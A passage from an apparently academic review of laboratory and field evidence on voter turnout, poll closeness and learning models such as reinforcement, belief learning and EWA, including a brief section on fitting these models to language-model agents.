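In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits (2008) asked subjects how likely their own choice was to be decisive. In each session, 20 people in two fixed groups of ten played 20 rounds. The instructions did not mention voting. Subjects could buy a "token" for $0.18, and everyone in the group that bought more tokens received $1.

Before each round, a coin toss decided which group would win a tie, and everyone knew the result. A member of the group that wins ties is therefore pivotal only if her side would otherwise be one vote behind, and a member of the other group only if the sides would otherwise be level. A pivotal vote turns a certain loss into a certain win and is worth the full dollar, so voting pays if the chance of being pivotal exceeds 0.18. If everyone else votes half the time, that chance is 0.176. Duffy and Tavits set the cost of voting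 very close to this point, where the model has practically only one equilibrium of the kind they were testing, with turnout of 50 per cent.

In four of the seven sessions, before choosing, subjects estimated their chance of being decisive and earned up to ten cents for accuracy. Their average estimate was 0.33, but the true frequency was 0.15. The gap narrowed over the rounds, especially in a session where decisive votes were rare, so subjects were slowly learning from the counts.

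Subjects' stated beliefs predicted their choices only weakly. Those who gave a probability above 0.18 should all have voted, but 52 per cent did. Of those who gave a lower probability, 40 per cent voted anyway. On average, 63 per cent of subjects were above the threshold, so the rule "vote if your stated chance exceeds the cost" correctly predicts about 55 per cent of the choices. This is only slightly better than predicting that nobody would vote, which would have been right 53 per cent of the time because turnout in these sessions was 47 per cent.

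A statistical model that also allowed for past rounds gave a clearer but still shallow slope. For an otherwise typical subject, the probability of voting rose from 0.15 at a stated chance of zero to 0.34 at a stated chance of one. The error-prone strategic voter of the previous experiment would have been far more responsive. Duffy and Tavits write that voter's probability of voting as

1 / (1 + e^(λ(c − p)))

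where p is the believed chance of being pivotal and λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. They cite an estimate of λ = 7 from Levine and Palfrey. With a cost of 0.18, this gives a probability of 0.22 when p is zero and almost 1 when p is one. The estimate comes from another experiment and may not carry over exactly, but a difference this large is hard to put down to that.

Poor measurement could explain part of it, because noise in a stated belief makes the belief seem less influential than it is. The most common answers were 0 and 0.5, which look more like rough impressions than calculated probabilities. But beliefs could also seem more influential than they are, because someone already inclined to vote might give a high number to match.

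The same model included whether a participant had voted in the previous round and whether they had won. Having voted predicted voting again more strongly than moving from the lowest to the highest stated belief did, which fits habit but also fits stable differences between people. Having won made no difference on average. This does not rule out reinforcement, which should make winning voters more likely to vote again and winning abstainers more likely to abstain again, so the average effect could easily be zero. Duffy and Tavits did not estimate the two effects separately.

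Their first rounds do not settle how inexperienced voters behave either. Turnout over rounds one to five was close to the strategic prediction of about one half, but people choosing at random would have produced the same figure. A better test would vary the sizes of the sides in the first round. With a cost of 0.25b, a strategic citizen who expects the others to vote half the time would vote when the sides are three against three and abstain when they are five against one, whereas a learner with no relevant experience would behave the same way in both cases.

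#### Expecting to win and expecting to lose

Strategic voters should stay at home when they expect their side to be either far ahead or far behind, so their turnout should peak when the expected lead is near zero. Agranov and colleagues tested this prediction with 198 subjects in 22 groups of nine, who took part in 440 elections.

Before each election the computer picked one of two jars. One held two red balls and one blue, and the other held two blue and one red. Each subject drew a ball and earned $2 if its colour won the election. Voting cost 25 or 50 cents. In some groups subjects knew only their own colour. In others they also learned which jar was in use, and so which colour probably had the majority. In the remaining groups they answered a poll about how they intended to vote and saw the totals. Everyone then predicted the vote count before deciding whether to vote.

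When subjects knew the jar, the underdog effect went into reverse.

| Cost of voting | Majority, predicted | Majority, observed | Minority, predicted | Minority, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 70% | 63% | 100% | 38% |
| 50 cents | 19% | 52% | 39% | 27% |

Supporters of the likely loser voted much less often than supporters of the likely winner. According to Agranov and colleagues, most other experiments have found the same. The exception is Levine and Palfrey's, which found a small underdog effect, meaning that supporters of the likely loser voted at a higher rate. Both strategic citizens and the learners modelled by Bendor and colleagues would show an underdog effect, so these results count against both accounts and do little to decide between them.

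The predicted counts show where the reversal comes from.

| What the subject expected | Own colour known | Jar known | Poll taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side loses by two votes or more | 29% voted | 26% | 22% |
| A tie or a one-vote margin | 46% | 59% | 62% |
| Own side wins by two votes or more (last ten rounds) | 52% | 55% | 50% |

Turnout rises as people's expectations move from a heavy defeat to a close contest, then stays roughly level, with no significant drop when they expect to win comfortably. With the jar known, 59 per cent voted in contests they expected to be close and 49 per cent in all the others. Nearly all of this gap comes from people who expected to lose, but pooling the two kinds of one-sided contest hides that and makes the result look like a textbook closeness effect.

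Agranov and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because some people enjoy voting for the winner. Mistaken forecasts do not explain it, because subjects who knew the jar or saw a poll predicted the margin fairly accurately. Nor does risk aversion, since a cautious voter should still lose interest in voting as her side's lead grows. They modelled the enjoyment as an addition to each subject's payoff and estimated its size from that subject's choices. For at least 30 per cent of subjects in every treatment, the best estimate was zero. A model with just two types of voter, one who places little value on backing the winner and one who values it at about a quarter of the prize, matched 78 per cent of decisions.

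A person who votes because she expects her side to win is still reasoning strategically, even though her forecast isn't about whether her vote will be pivotal. The experiment is therefore evidence against one theory of why forecasts matter to voters, but fairly good evidence that they do matter. Subjects' responses to the polls also support this claim. Turnout was 29 per cent when the poll showed the subject's side well behind and 60 per cent when it showed a near tie, and subjects made these decisions before anyone saw a result. Großer and Schram (2008) also found that polls raised turnout in the laboratory, and that turnout was very high when the polls showed equal support.

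Subjects probably arrived with this tendency, since turnout showed no trend over the 20 rounds and the researchers saw little sign of learning in general. Learning could in principle produce some of it, if a subject had separate propensities to vote when her side was ahead and when it was behind, and found that voting when ahead usually ended well.

Past outcomes also mattered. Agranov and colleagues estimated the effect of the last election, controlling for what each subject expected of the next. Having voted and won raised the probability of voting again by 32 percentage points among those who knew only their own colour, 40 points among those who knew the jar, and 17 points among those who took a poll. The estimates exclude people who always or never voted, and they separate the effect of winning from the effect of having voted.

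This is what reinforcement would look like, and a pure forecaster has no reason to behave this way. But the match is incomplete, because staying at home and winning had no significant effect on turnout. That outcome pays $2, the best result available, so a reinforcement learner should be most likely to repeat it. Perhaps subjects credited themselves with a victory when they had voted and did not think about their choice when they had not. In the same estimates, each extra vote by which members of the minority expected to lose made them 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to vote. Forecasts and past rewards therefore both appear to have influenced the same people.

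### Polls and turnout in real elections

Laboratory groups are small enough for a single vote to matter fairly often. In a state or national election it almost never does, and field experiments test whether information about how close the race is still changes what voters do.

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, ran an experiment during the 2010 elections for US state governors. They asked voters how close they expected the race to be, showed them randomly assigned polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable lead, and asked again. The polls changed people's expectations, but those who came to expect a closer race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also varied the polls people saw and found little relationship between the polls and turnout.

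These voters overestimated the chance of a very close result. By their own estimates, the closer poll gave them a better reason to vote, but they did not act on it. This would not be surprising if they had known the true odds of casting a decisive vote.

Such an average might not show a response that differs by side. Agranov and colleagues point out that the experiment did not account for which candidate each person favoured, and a closer poll is good news for one side and bad news for the other. Their own laboratory figures suggest that averaging the two sides would weaken the effect but not remove it. When participants knew the jar, turnout was 26 per cent among those expecting clear defeat and 55 per cent among those expecting clear victory. Turnout in an equal mix of the two would be about 41 per cent, well below the 59 per cent in close contests.

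Bursztyn and colleagues offer a different explanation for the null result, and for a similar one in an earlier experiment by Enos and Fowler. Experimenters can't keep voters from seeing polls other than the one they are shown, so by election day both groups may have read the same news and formed the same beliefs. Gerber and colleagues also warn that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much their polls changed voters' beliefs. The null result is therefore weaker evidence against forecasting than it first appears.

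Later work has also produced a positive result, reported in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (2024). Biggers, Hendry and Huber criticise some earlier experiments for comparing a message about closeness with one that encouraged voting on other grounds. Turnout may differ between two such messages because one is the better appeal.

#### The Swiss polls

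The Swiss referenda avoid the problem of private information because a national poll reaches everyone at about the same time. For 52 voting days between 2001 and 2019, Bursztyn and colleagues had daily counts of the votes arriving in the canton of Geneva, where 90 per cent of voters post their ballots. The last national poll usually came out 11 days before the vote, when many ballots had yet to arrive. They could therefore compare turnout before and after a poll while holding the issue on the ballot constant.

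In the average poll, the trailing side had about 38 per cent. When a poll was closer than average by one standard deviation, or 7.65 percentage points, turnout among those who had not yet voted was about 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days, or about 1.2 points in total. The increase did not seem to come from people who would have voted later anyway, because daily turnout up to the day of the vote stayed no lower than after other polls.

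The reaction came before any new result, which rules out a learner with a single propensity to vote, but not one with separate propensities for close and lopsided polls, since Geneva's voters had years of experience with both. The introduction of polls in 1998 offers a partial check. Before then, when a national vote was closer by one standard deviation, turnout was about 1.7 points higher in municipalities whose politics resembled the country's, but only 0.7 points higher in the others. Once there were polls, it was about 2.5 points higher in both. People in unusual municipalities evidently began to respond to national closeness when they could see it. However, these are averages over two long periods. A response at the first vote with a poll, before anyone could have learned what tends to follow a close poll, would be much better evidence of forecasting.

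Even a forecaster would have to overestimate her chance of casting the deciding vote to react as the Swiss did. If two million people vote and she expects an even split, with a standard error of three percentage points, that chance is about 1 in 150,000. Most of the polls in the study pointed to contests far less close than that. The Swiss results are good evidence that voters respond to expected closeness, but they give little reason to think that voters correctly estimate the chance that one vote will decide the result.

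The Swiss results also fit the laboratory results better than they first appear to. Bursztyn and colleagues found that a closer poll raised turnout most where the trailing side had most support. When the poll was one standard deviation closer than average, turnout was about half a point higher in a municipality with 20 points more support for the trailing side than another in the same canton. They call this an underdog effect, whereas Agranov and colleagues found that the likely losers voted less. But a closer poll moves the trailing side from expecting a clear defeat to expecting a contest, and laboratory turnout rose steeply between those two expectations. Laboratory turnout hardly changed between expecting a contest and expecting a clear win, so a closer poll should have little effect on the leading side. Bursztyn and colleagues compared municipalities because nobody can observe how each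 Swiss citizen voted, though the trailing side's share of the vote also rose in the municipalities where it had more support.

### Campaigns, newspapers and duty

A closeness effect can also arise when voters neither calculate their chance of deciding the election nor learn from past ones. Ron Shachar and Barry Nalebuff argued in 1999 that political leaders do the calculating. A party organiser who can bring out thousands of supporters has a realistic chance of changing the result, especially in a close race. Leaders therefore work harder where they expect the race to be close, and citizens respond to the phone calls and visits. State-by-state results of US presidential elections fitted this account. On this account, the leaders reason strategically, and an observer who attributed that reasoning to the voters would be wrong.

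News coverage can have a similar effect. Newspapers and broadcasters give more space to a close race, which may make the election seem more important or remind people that it is happening. Important issues may also be more divisive and more likely to bring people out to vote. In the Swiss data, closer referenda had more advertising and voters rated them as more important, so a plain correlation between closeness and turnout would have mixed these influences with any direct effect of closeness.

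The timing in Geneva helps to separate them. Advertisements in the canton's two main newspapers also increased after a closer poll, but only on the third day, when turnout had already been higher for two days. Swiss law bans political advertising on television and radio, so campaigns had fewer ways to react that the newspaper counts would miss. Those counts would not include emails and phone calls from party volunteers, but these would have had to go out almost as soon as the poll did to affect the first day's ballots.

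To examine the role of newspapers, Bursztyn and colleagues compared cantons voting on the same question. The effect was larger in places with more coverage of the poll, even when that coverage came from papers read mainly in another canton. Voters there did not rate the issue as more important, and their papers did not carry more political advertisements. This favours information over general excitement as the explanation, although a front-page story about a close vote can excite people in ways that a survey question about importance would not measure.

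Random assignment deals with both problems more directly. Gerber and colleagues gave different polls to people living through the same campaign, so neither the parties' efforts nor the news could explain a difference between the groups. They found hardly any difference. Laboratory experiments have no parties or newspapers, so the closeness effects found there must come from the subjects themselves.

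Duty is harder to exclude, because people can still act on it in a laboratory. Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin proposed in 2004 that citizens ask which voting rule would be best for their side if everyone on it followed the rule, and then follow it themselves. Under this rule, each person votes if her cost of voting is below a limit that depends on how much her side stands to gain from extra votes. Coate and Conlin applied the idea to local referenda in Texas on the sale of alcohol. A citizen who works out such a rule for herself, too, has to forecast how many people on the other side will vote, while someone who has merely absorbed the norm that decent people turn out for close votes makes no such forecast.

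A duty of this kind can sustain high turnout in a close contest, however little one vote is worth to the person who casts it. If each side has 5,000 citizens and everyone else votes half the time, a vote brings the voter an expected gain of 0.008b. It brings the same gain to each of the other 4,999 people on her side, so the side gains about 40b in total, far more than the cost of 0.25b. If the sides are 5,500 and 4,500, even the total gain is effectively zero. Group-minded voters would therefore show a strong closeness effect in electorates where self-interested voters would not vote at all.

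None of the field studies rules out that people vote in close elections because they feel obliged to. A citizen with that sense of duty would also react to a Swiss poll on the day she read it. Agranov and colleagues tested one form of ethical voting, in which people support whatever benefits the whole group of nine, and found little sign of it, but they did not test loyalty to one's own colour. Comparing electoral systems does not help much either. Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2013) showed that when two parties have similar support, turnout is higher if the winner takes all than if the parties share power, and that the reverse holds when one party has a much larger base. They got this result whether they assumed self-interested voters, ethical voters or parties that mobilise their supporters.

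Varying the number of voters is a better way to tell duty from self-interest. If an evenly divided electorate grows from 50 citizens a side to 5,000, the gain from one vote falls from 0.08b to 0.008b for the voter but rises from about 4b to about 40b for her whole side. Self-interested voters should therefore turn out less in the larger electorate, and group-minded voters should not. Turnout fell with size in Levine and Palfrey's experiment, which is evidence against a duty rule, at least among strangers in a laboratory. It is not evidence against reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learners also turn out less as the electorate grows.

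## Fitting rival learning models to individual choices

When strategic voters and reinforcement learners produce the same turnout, an analyst can examine each person's choices in each election. A learning model assigns a probability to each choice, based on the person's experience so far. Two models may predict the same total turnout but differ in who they predict will vote next. Fowler used individual voting histories to compare two kinds of reinforcement. Economists have used the same approach to compare reinforcement with belief learning, often in a game where the group total is known to be misleading.

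### The market entry game

In the market entry game, each member of a group decides, without consulting the others, whether to enter a market or stay out. Staying out pays a fixed amount v. Entering pays

v + r × (capacity − number of entrants)

where r is positive, so entering is better only while the entrants number fewer than the capacity. Drivers choosing between a fast road that clogs and a slow one that doesn't face much the same problem.

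The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an early market entry experiment, and *Coordination and Miss-Coordination in Market Entry Games* (Bejarano and Shortle, 2011) reproduces his later recollection of it. Within a few rounds the number of entrants came within one or two of the equilibrium number, yet no sensible strategy emerged from the participants' own accounts or the statistics. The results "struck me as magical", Kahneman wrote, until he realised that "no other pattern could be sustained". When few people enter, entry pays well and attracts more of them, and when too many enter, it pays badly and some leave. This adjustment happens whether people predict what the crowd will do or only notice what they earned.

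In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport tested how much information players need to coordinate their entry into a market. Twelve players faced a market with a capacity of eight. In one condition they did not know the payoff rule and learned only their own payoff after each round, but entry still reached the equilibrium level after five rounds. A simple reinforcement model had predicted quick convergence. Entry close to capacity is therefore very weak evidence that anyone is forecasting.

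The total also doesn't show who enters. If eight of twelve players enter on average, the same eight may enter every time, or all twelve may enter two thirds of the time. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, found substantial differences between individuals that did not shrink with practice, although the groups stayed close to equilibrium.

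### Three learning models

The usual models keep a score for each action and turn the scores into choice probabilities. Economists call the score a propensity or an attraction.

In the basic reinforcement model of Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, an agent adds each payoff to the score of the action that earned it:

new score of the chosen action = old score + payoff received

new score of any other action = old score

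probability of an action = its score / the sum of all scores

Payoffs have to be positive, because a negative score would make the probabilities meaningless. Since the scores keep growing, each new payoff makes less difference and learning slows down.

For a belief learner, let B(k) be the probability she gives to the others doing k, let N be the weight of her past experience, and let φ, between 0 and 1, be the share of that weight she retains from one round to the next:

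new B(k) = (φN × old B(k) + 1) / (φN + 1) if the others did k

new B(k) = φN × old B(k) / (φN + 1) if they did not

With φ = 1 her beliefs are plain averages of the past (including whatever she believed at the start), and with φ near 0 only the last round counts. If π(j, k) is the payoff from action j when the others do k, the expected payoff from j is

E(j) = sum over k of B(k) × π(j, k)

and she chooses j with probability

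e^(λE(j)) / sum over all actions i of e^(λE(i))

where λ measures how closely her choices follow her expected payoffs.

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two approaches in a model known as EWA. It keeps a score A(j) for every action:

new N = ρN + 1

new A(j) = (φN × old A(j) + w(j) × π(j)) / new N

Here π(j) is the payoff action j earned, or would have earned, given what the other agents did. The weight w(j) is 1 for the action the agent took and δ for every other action. The scores replace expected payoffs in the exponential formula above.

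The key parameter, δ, is the weight on forgone payoffs. With δ = 0, the agent learns only from payoffs it received, like a reinforcement learner. With δ = 1, it learns equally from payoffs it missed, and if ρ also equals φ, it makes the same choices as the belief learner. In three sets of experimental data, Camerer and Ho generally estimated δ at around 0.5. They rejected both pure models in most cases, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss.

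### One round by hand

Suppose a citizen in the turnout game, with b = 1 and c = 0.25, starts with an even chance of voting, stays at home, and sees her side lose. Adding 0.25 to every payoff avoids negative numbers, so staying at home and losing is now worth 0.25. Voting would have been worth 0.5 on average if her side lost by one vote, because it would have forced a tie, and 0 if her side lost by thousands.

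Let both Roth–Erev scores start at 1. For the other models, let φ, ρ and N all be 1 and λ be 4, with equal starting scores. The belief learner initially believes her vote has a one-half chance of being pivotal, which makes her indifferent.

After the one-vote defeat, the belief learner raises that chance to (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. The expected advantage of voting is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125, and her probability of voting is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. After a heavy defeat, the chance instead drops to 0.25 and her probability of voting drops to 0.38. The Roth–Erev learner adds 0.25 to the score for staying at home after either defeat, so she votes with probability 1/2.25, or 0.44.

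| Model | Next chance of voting, after losing by one vote | After losing by thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Roth–Erev reinforcement | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| EWA, δ = 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| EWA, δ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| EWA, δ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Belief learning | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Bendor and colleagues' rule (aspiration 0.5, learning rate 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The reinforcement models differ even in the direction of the change they predict. Bendor and colleagues' citizen is disappointed, so she becomes more likely to vote. The Roth–Erev learner has no aspiration level, and any positive payoff strengthens the action that produced it, so a positive payoff for staying at home makes her less likely to vote. Under the original payoffs, in which staying at home and losing is worth 0, her probability of voting would not have changed. Finding that people vote more after a defeat therefore does not refute reinforcement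 in general.

The difference between the two columns is a more reliable guide. It is zero for the reinforcement models, 0.12 for EWA with δ = 0.5 and 0.24 for EWA with δ = 1, and it stays almost the same if the modeller uses the original payoffs. So the test is whether people who stayed at home respond differently to narrow and heavy defeats.

To fit a model, the analyst multiplies the probabilities it gives to the choices each person made, and searches for the settings that make this product largest. Suppose the citizen votes after her one-vote defeat. The belief model gave that choice a probability of 0.62 and EWA with δ = 0 gave it 0.38, a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. One choice is weak evidence, but ten independent choices with the same ratio would favour the belief model by about 150 to 1.

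### The limit on what a good fit can show

The belief learner and EWA with δ = 1 have identical rows in the table, and with these settings they would have identical rows after any history. Substituting the belief learner's new beliefs into her expected payoff gives

new E(j) = (φN × old E(j) + π(j)) / (φN + 1)

Beliefs no longer appear in this formula. A counterfactual learner, which does not forecast what other players will do, can keep a running average of the payoff each action would have given. If it starts with the same values as the belief learner, it will make the same choices in every round, so an agent's choices cannot show which of the two it is, however many rounds it plays.

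Duffy and Hopkins (2004) note in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* that, with more than two players, the two kinds of learning can differ, depending on whether beliefs allow for correlation between opponents' choices. This does not help tell them apart in the market entry game, because the expected payoff from entering depends only on the expected number of entrants.

*A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (Erev, Ert and Roth, 2010) shows how people can respond to forgone payoffs with little basis for predicting what others will do. In its experiment, 120 students played market entry games in groups of four. After each round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid, but nobody explained how payoffs depended on the group. Whether a student repeated her choice correlated slightly more with the last forgone payoff (0.06)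 than with the payoff she received (0.05), though both correlations were tiny. A model with a high δ might describe such a player quite well, but that would not show that she was predicting the other three players' choices.

A low δ is stronger evidence against belief learning than a high δ is for it. A belief learner has to respond to forgone payoffs, so if an agent could see them and an accurate estimate of δ is close to zero, belief learning is unlikely. When δ is high, choices in a fixed game are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of learner, and researchers need other evidence, such as an experiment that removes information or changes what other players earn.

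### Sorting into entrants and non-entrants

Duffy and Hopkins proved that in the market entry game, unless the capacity is a whole number, both Roth–Erev reinforcement and a noisy form of belief learning eventually lead to sorting, in which some players always enter and the rest always stay out. Sorting is visible in individual histories but not in the totals. It happens because a player who happens to enter more often makes entry less rewarding for the others, so they enter less, which makes entry more rewarding for her, and the difference grows.

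Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, derived an equation for the spread of propensities among reinforcement learners. In their model, total entry approaches capacity faster than individuals sort themselves into those who enter and those who stay out. A short experiment may therefore end with total entry stable but people still switching in and out, which looks like deliberate randomising but is an early stage of learning.

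Duffy and Hopkins had groups of six students play 100 rounds to give sorting more time. Staying out paid $8 and the capacity was 2.1, so entering paid $8.20 with two entrants and $6.20 with three. When the group has sorted fully, two players enter and four stay out. The researchers measured sorting with an inequality index that is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.667 if the same two players make all the entries.

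| What players saw after each round | Average index, last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0.62 |
| Number of entrants and both payoffs | 0.50 |
| The same, plus each player's choice | 0.65 |

Players in the first condition did not know the payoff rule or even that they were playing a game with other people, but they came close to sorting. So sorting is no better evidence of forecasting than total entry is.

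Duffy and Hopkins tested how each player's choices depended on two averages from her past rounds, the payoff she received when she entered and the payoff she would have received from entering when she stayed out. They also allowed each player a different baseline tendency to enter. When players saw only their own payoff, the payoffs they had received from entering predicted entry. When they also saw the number of entrants, the forgone payoffs predicted entry and the received payoffs had no significant effect. The same people would probably have looked like reinforcement learners in one condition and like counterfactual or belief learners in the other, so a fitted δ depends partly on what information the experiment gives players. The estimates exclude about a quarter of the players, who nearly always or nearly never entered, because their choices hardly varied.

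Showing each player's choice had the most surprising effect. Two of the three groups with this information sorted completely, one from round 54 and the other from round 85, and no group in the other conditions did. Neither learning model predicts any benefit from this information. A belief learner who tracks all five opponents separately expects the same number of entrants as one who tracks only the total. Three groups per condition is a small sample, but the result suggests that players used knowledge of who made each choice in a way that neither model includes.

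### Players who anticipate others' learning

Some players may have been trying to influence what the others learned. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) extends EWA to allow for this. In the model, some players are adaptive and follow the EWA formulas. Others are sophisticated, meaning that they predict what the adaptive players will do and choose a best response, with some error.

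After a one-vote defeat, a belief learner becomes more likely to vote because close results now seem more common. A sophisticated citizen may instead stay at home, because she realises that others on her side who abstained will have drawn the same conclusion. If enough of them are likely to vote next time, her own vote may not be needed.

Sophisticated players may also look several rounds ahead and teach other players. In the market entry game, a teacher would keep entering at a loss until someone else gave up. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho later modelled teaching by one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. Teaching makes sense only if the teacher will meet the same players again, so comparing fixed and changing groups would help to identify it.

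Duffy and Hopkins looked for teaching and found one plausible case, in the group that had sorted by round 54. Three players kept competing for two places, and at one stage each was averaging $6.20 a round when staying out paid $8. A permanent place was worth only 20 cents a round more than staying out. Over 100 rounds, a three-way contest at the start pays for itself only if it ends within ten rounds. This one cost each player about $18 in rounds 31 to 40 alone, and the group was fully sorted for only 57 rounds, which would bring a winner at most $11.40. The students were paid for four rounds drawn at random, which changes the scale but not the comparison. If the players were teaching, they lost more than they could gain by it, and stubbornness would explain their choices at least as well.

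Good evidence for the sophisticated type would be evidence of strategic reasoning in a way that a high δ is not, because sophisticated players forecast by definition. But adding a type of player also makes a model more flexible, so it can fit better just by fitting behaviour that the adaptive formulas get wrong for other reasons.

### Checking whether a fit can be trusted

#### Recovering a known model

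Before fitting rival models to real people's choices, an analyst can check whether the method can identify the correct model. She simulates players who follow one of the models, with the same payoffs and number of rounds as in the experiment, then fits all the models to the simulated choices and records which fits best. She repeats this many times for each model. If a belief-learning model often fits simulated reinforcement learners best, then finding that it also fits real people best is only weak evidence that they are belief learners.

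Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four ways of identifying learning rules, and all of them had difficulty telling the rules apart. Salmon's follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, describes typical tests as having little power to reject incorrect models. It also reports an experiment in which people seemed to change their decision rule over time, which a model with one fixed rule would miss. In *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, James and Reagle looked for the cause of the difficulty by simulating EWA bidders with known settings and measuring how much each setting affected the bidders' scores.

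Suppose the citizen in the turnout example really has δ = 1, and every informative round is like her one-vote defeat. An analyst would then need about 25 such rounds, on average, to favour δ = 1 over δ = 0 by 20 to 1, and about 100 to favour it over δ = 0.5 by the same margin. If one election in five is that close, getting 100 informative rounds would take about 500 elections. Subjects in Duffy and Tavits's voting experiment took part in only 20.

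#### Differences between individuals

Analysts often deal with the shortage of data by pooling all players and estimating one set of parameters. Camerer and Ho (1998) acknowledge in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* that their own earlier estimates treated all players as copies of one representative agent. Wilcox (2006) showed that when players differ, pooling can severely bias estimates in favour of reinforcement over belief learning.

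Suppose one person enters the market 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, whatever happens, so that neither is learning. Their pooled entry rate is 50 per cent, but someone who entered in the last round enters again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Past choices predict future ones here only because they show which person is choosing. A reinforcement model builds its scores from a player's own past choices, so it fits this pattern even though nobody is learning. A belief model doesn't, because it relies on the behaviour of others, which is nearly the same for every player in a large group.

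Such differences are common. Erev and colleagues compared how often the same students entered in 180 pairs of games and found a positive correlation in 84 per cent of the pairs. The remedy is to let parameters vary between people. Wilcox found that even a rough allowance for this variation greatly reduces the bias. Separate baselines, like those of Duffy and Hopkins, partly account for the differences, but they can also hide real reinforcement. A player who tried entering early, did well and never stopped will look much like someone who always preferred to enter. The two are easiest to tell apart in the early rounds, before habits have formed.

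#### Predicting new games

A flexible model can fit one set of choices closely without having captured how people learn, so it should also predict choices that were not used to fit it. Predicting later rounds of the same game is a weak test. In the experiment by Erev and colleagues, students repeated their last choice 75 per cent of the time, so a model that always predicts a repeat would do well. Predicting choices in a new game is harder because the payoffs change, and a model tuned to the old payoffs cannot simply reproduce the patterns it was fitted to.

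Erev and colleagues designed their experiment as the first half of such a test. They drew 40 games at random, published the results and invited other researchers to predict behaviour in a second set of games. The table shows how well some of their own models fitted the first 40 games, with scores averaged over entry, earnings and switching (lower is better).

| Model | Learns from forgone payoffs | Error |
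|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | No | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement, adjusted for variable payoffs | No | 5.2 |
| Belief-type learning | Yes | 7.6 |
| Belief-type learning, adjusted | Yes | 3.7 |
| EWA | Partly (δ = 0.5) | 6.6 |
| Small samples of experience, with inertia | Yes | 1.5 |

The adjustment, which makes players less sensitive to payoffs when payoffs vary a lot, improves the fit more than learning from forgone payoffs does. An analyst who compared adjusted reinforcement with unadjusted belief learning would prefer reinforcement, while one who treated both alike would prefer belief learning. Small differences in the table should carry little weight, because Ion Juvina found an error in the paper and a correction appeared later that year.

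In the best model in the table, players don't forecast what others will do. They mostly repeat their last choice unless something surprising happens, and otherwise tend to pick whichever option did better in a few remembered rounds. A similar model, also based on remembered cases, had won an earlier competition to predict decisions individuals made alone. Comparing only reinforcement and belief learning can therefore leave out the best explanation. The students had not seen the payoff rule, though, so the result is not evidence that people in general don't forecast.

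EWA has also done well on new games. A later "self-tuning" version replaced most of its settings with functions of the player's experience, leaving one setting to estimate. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong tested this version on seven games. It predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original EWA did, and reliably better than an equilibrium model.

### Applying the models to AI agents

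Studies of AI agents have begun to use self-tuning EWA, though so far more as a benchmark than as a model of the agents. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared it with people and with agents built on two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded. Two players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of their average won. The lower number always wins this game, so 0 is the best choice.

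The EWA player's guesses averaged 11 and barely varied, while people's averaged 29 and varied widely. The researchers also converted guesses into steps of reasoning, and on that measure the most elaborately prompted Haiku agent came very close to the human average. Sonnet was further away overall, and more elaborate prompts tended to make it worse. These results aren't evidence about how the agents learn, because the agents played only once and the researchers took EWA's settings from earlier work on human players instead of estimating them from the agents' choices. EWA had no previous rounds to learn from, so its guesses came from its assumed starting scores.

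Fitting a learning model to an AI agent requires repeated play, but it avoids some of the difficulties of fitting one to people. An analyst can give the same agent two histories that differ only in whether its side lost the last election by one vote or by thousands, and sample its next choice 1,000 times after each. The difference between the two voting rates would then have a standard error of about two percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 0, 12 and 24 point differences in the worked example. This method also removes the bias from pooling, because every choice comes from the same agent with the same past, apart from the margin of the loss. But those predicted differences depend on the assumed λ and N, so the analyst would have to estimate both from other histories before estimating δ.

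## Changing what agents know and what others are paid

When two kinds of learner make identical choices in a fixed game, an experimenter can tell them apart by changing something that affects the choices of only one kind.

Suppose the cost of voting rises for Democrats, and everyone hears about it before the next election. The news does not affect a Republican reinforcement learner, because her propensity to vote depends on her past payoffs. Nor does it affect a counterfactual learner, who relies on a record of forgone payoffs, or a belief learner, who relies on a record of Democratic turnout. Only a citizen who forecasts from incentives will expect fewer Democratic votes, and she may change her decision at once. If the news were instead that few Democrats had voted in a neighbouring district, a belief learner might also react, but the reinforcement and counterfactual learners still would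 not, because they do not forecast.

These differences are short-lived. Once fewer Democrats vote, Republicans win more often, which gives every kind of learner a reason to change based on its own payoffs. The kinds of learner are therefore easiest to tell apart by their first choice after the news.

In elections, polls can change what voters know. With trained AI agents, researchers can swap an agent's partners or force one of them to deviate. Laboratory economists have also replaced people with programs that do not model other players, hidden the game from its players, changed only another player's payoffs, and withheld feedback.

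### Replacing traders with random programs

In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Human traders in laboratory auctions usually capture most of the possible gains from trade, although each knows only what the good is worth to them. A natural explanation is that the traders are shrewd and read one another's intentions.

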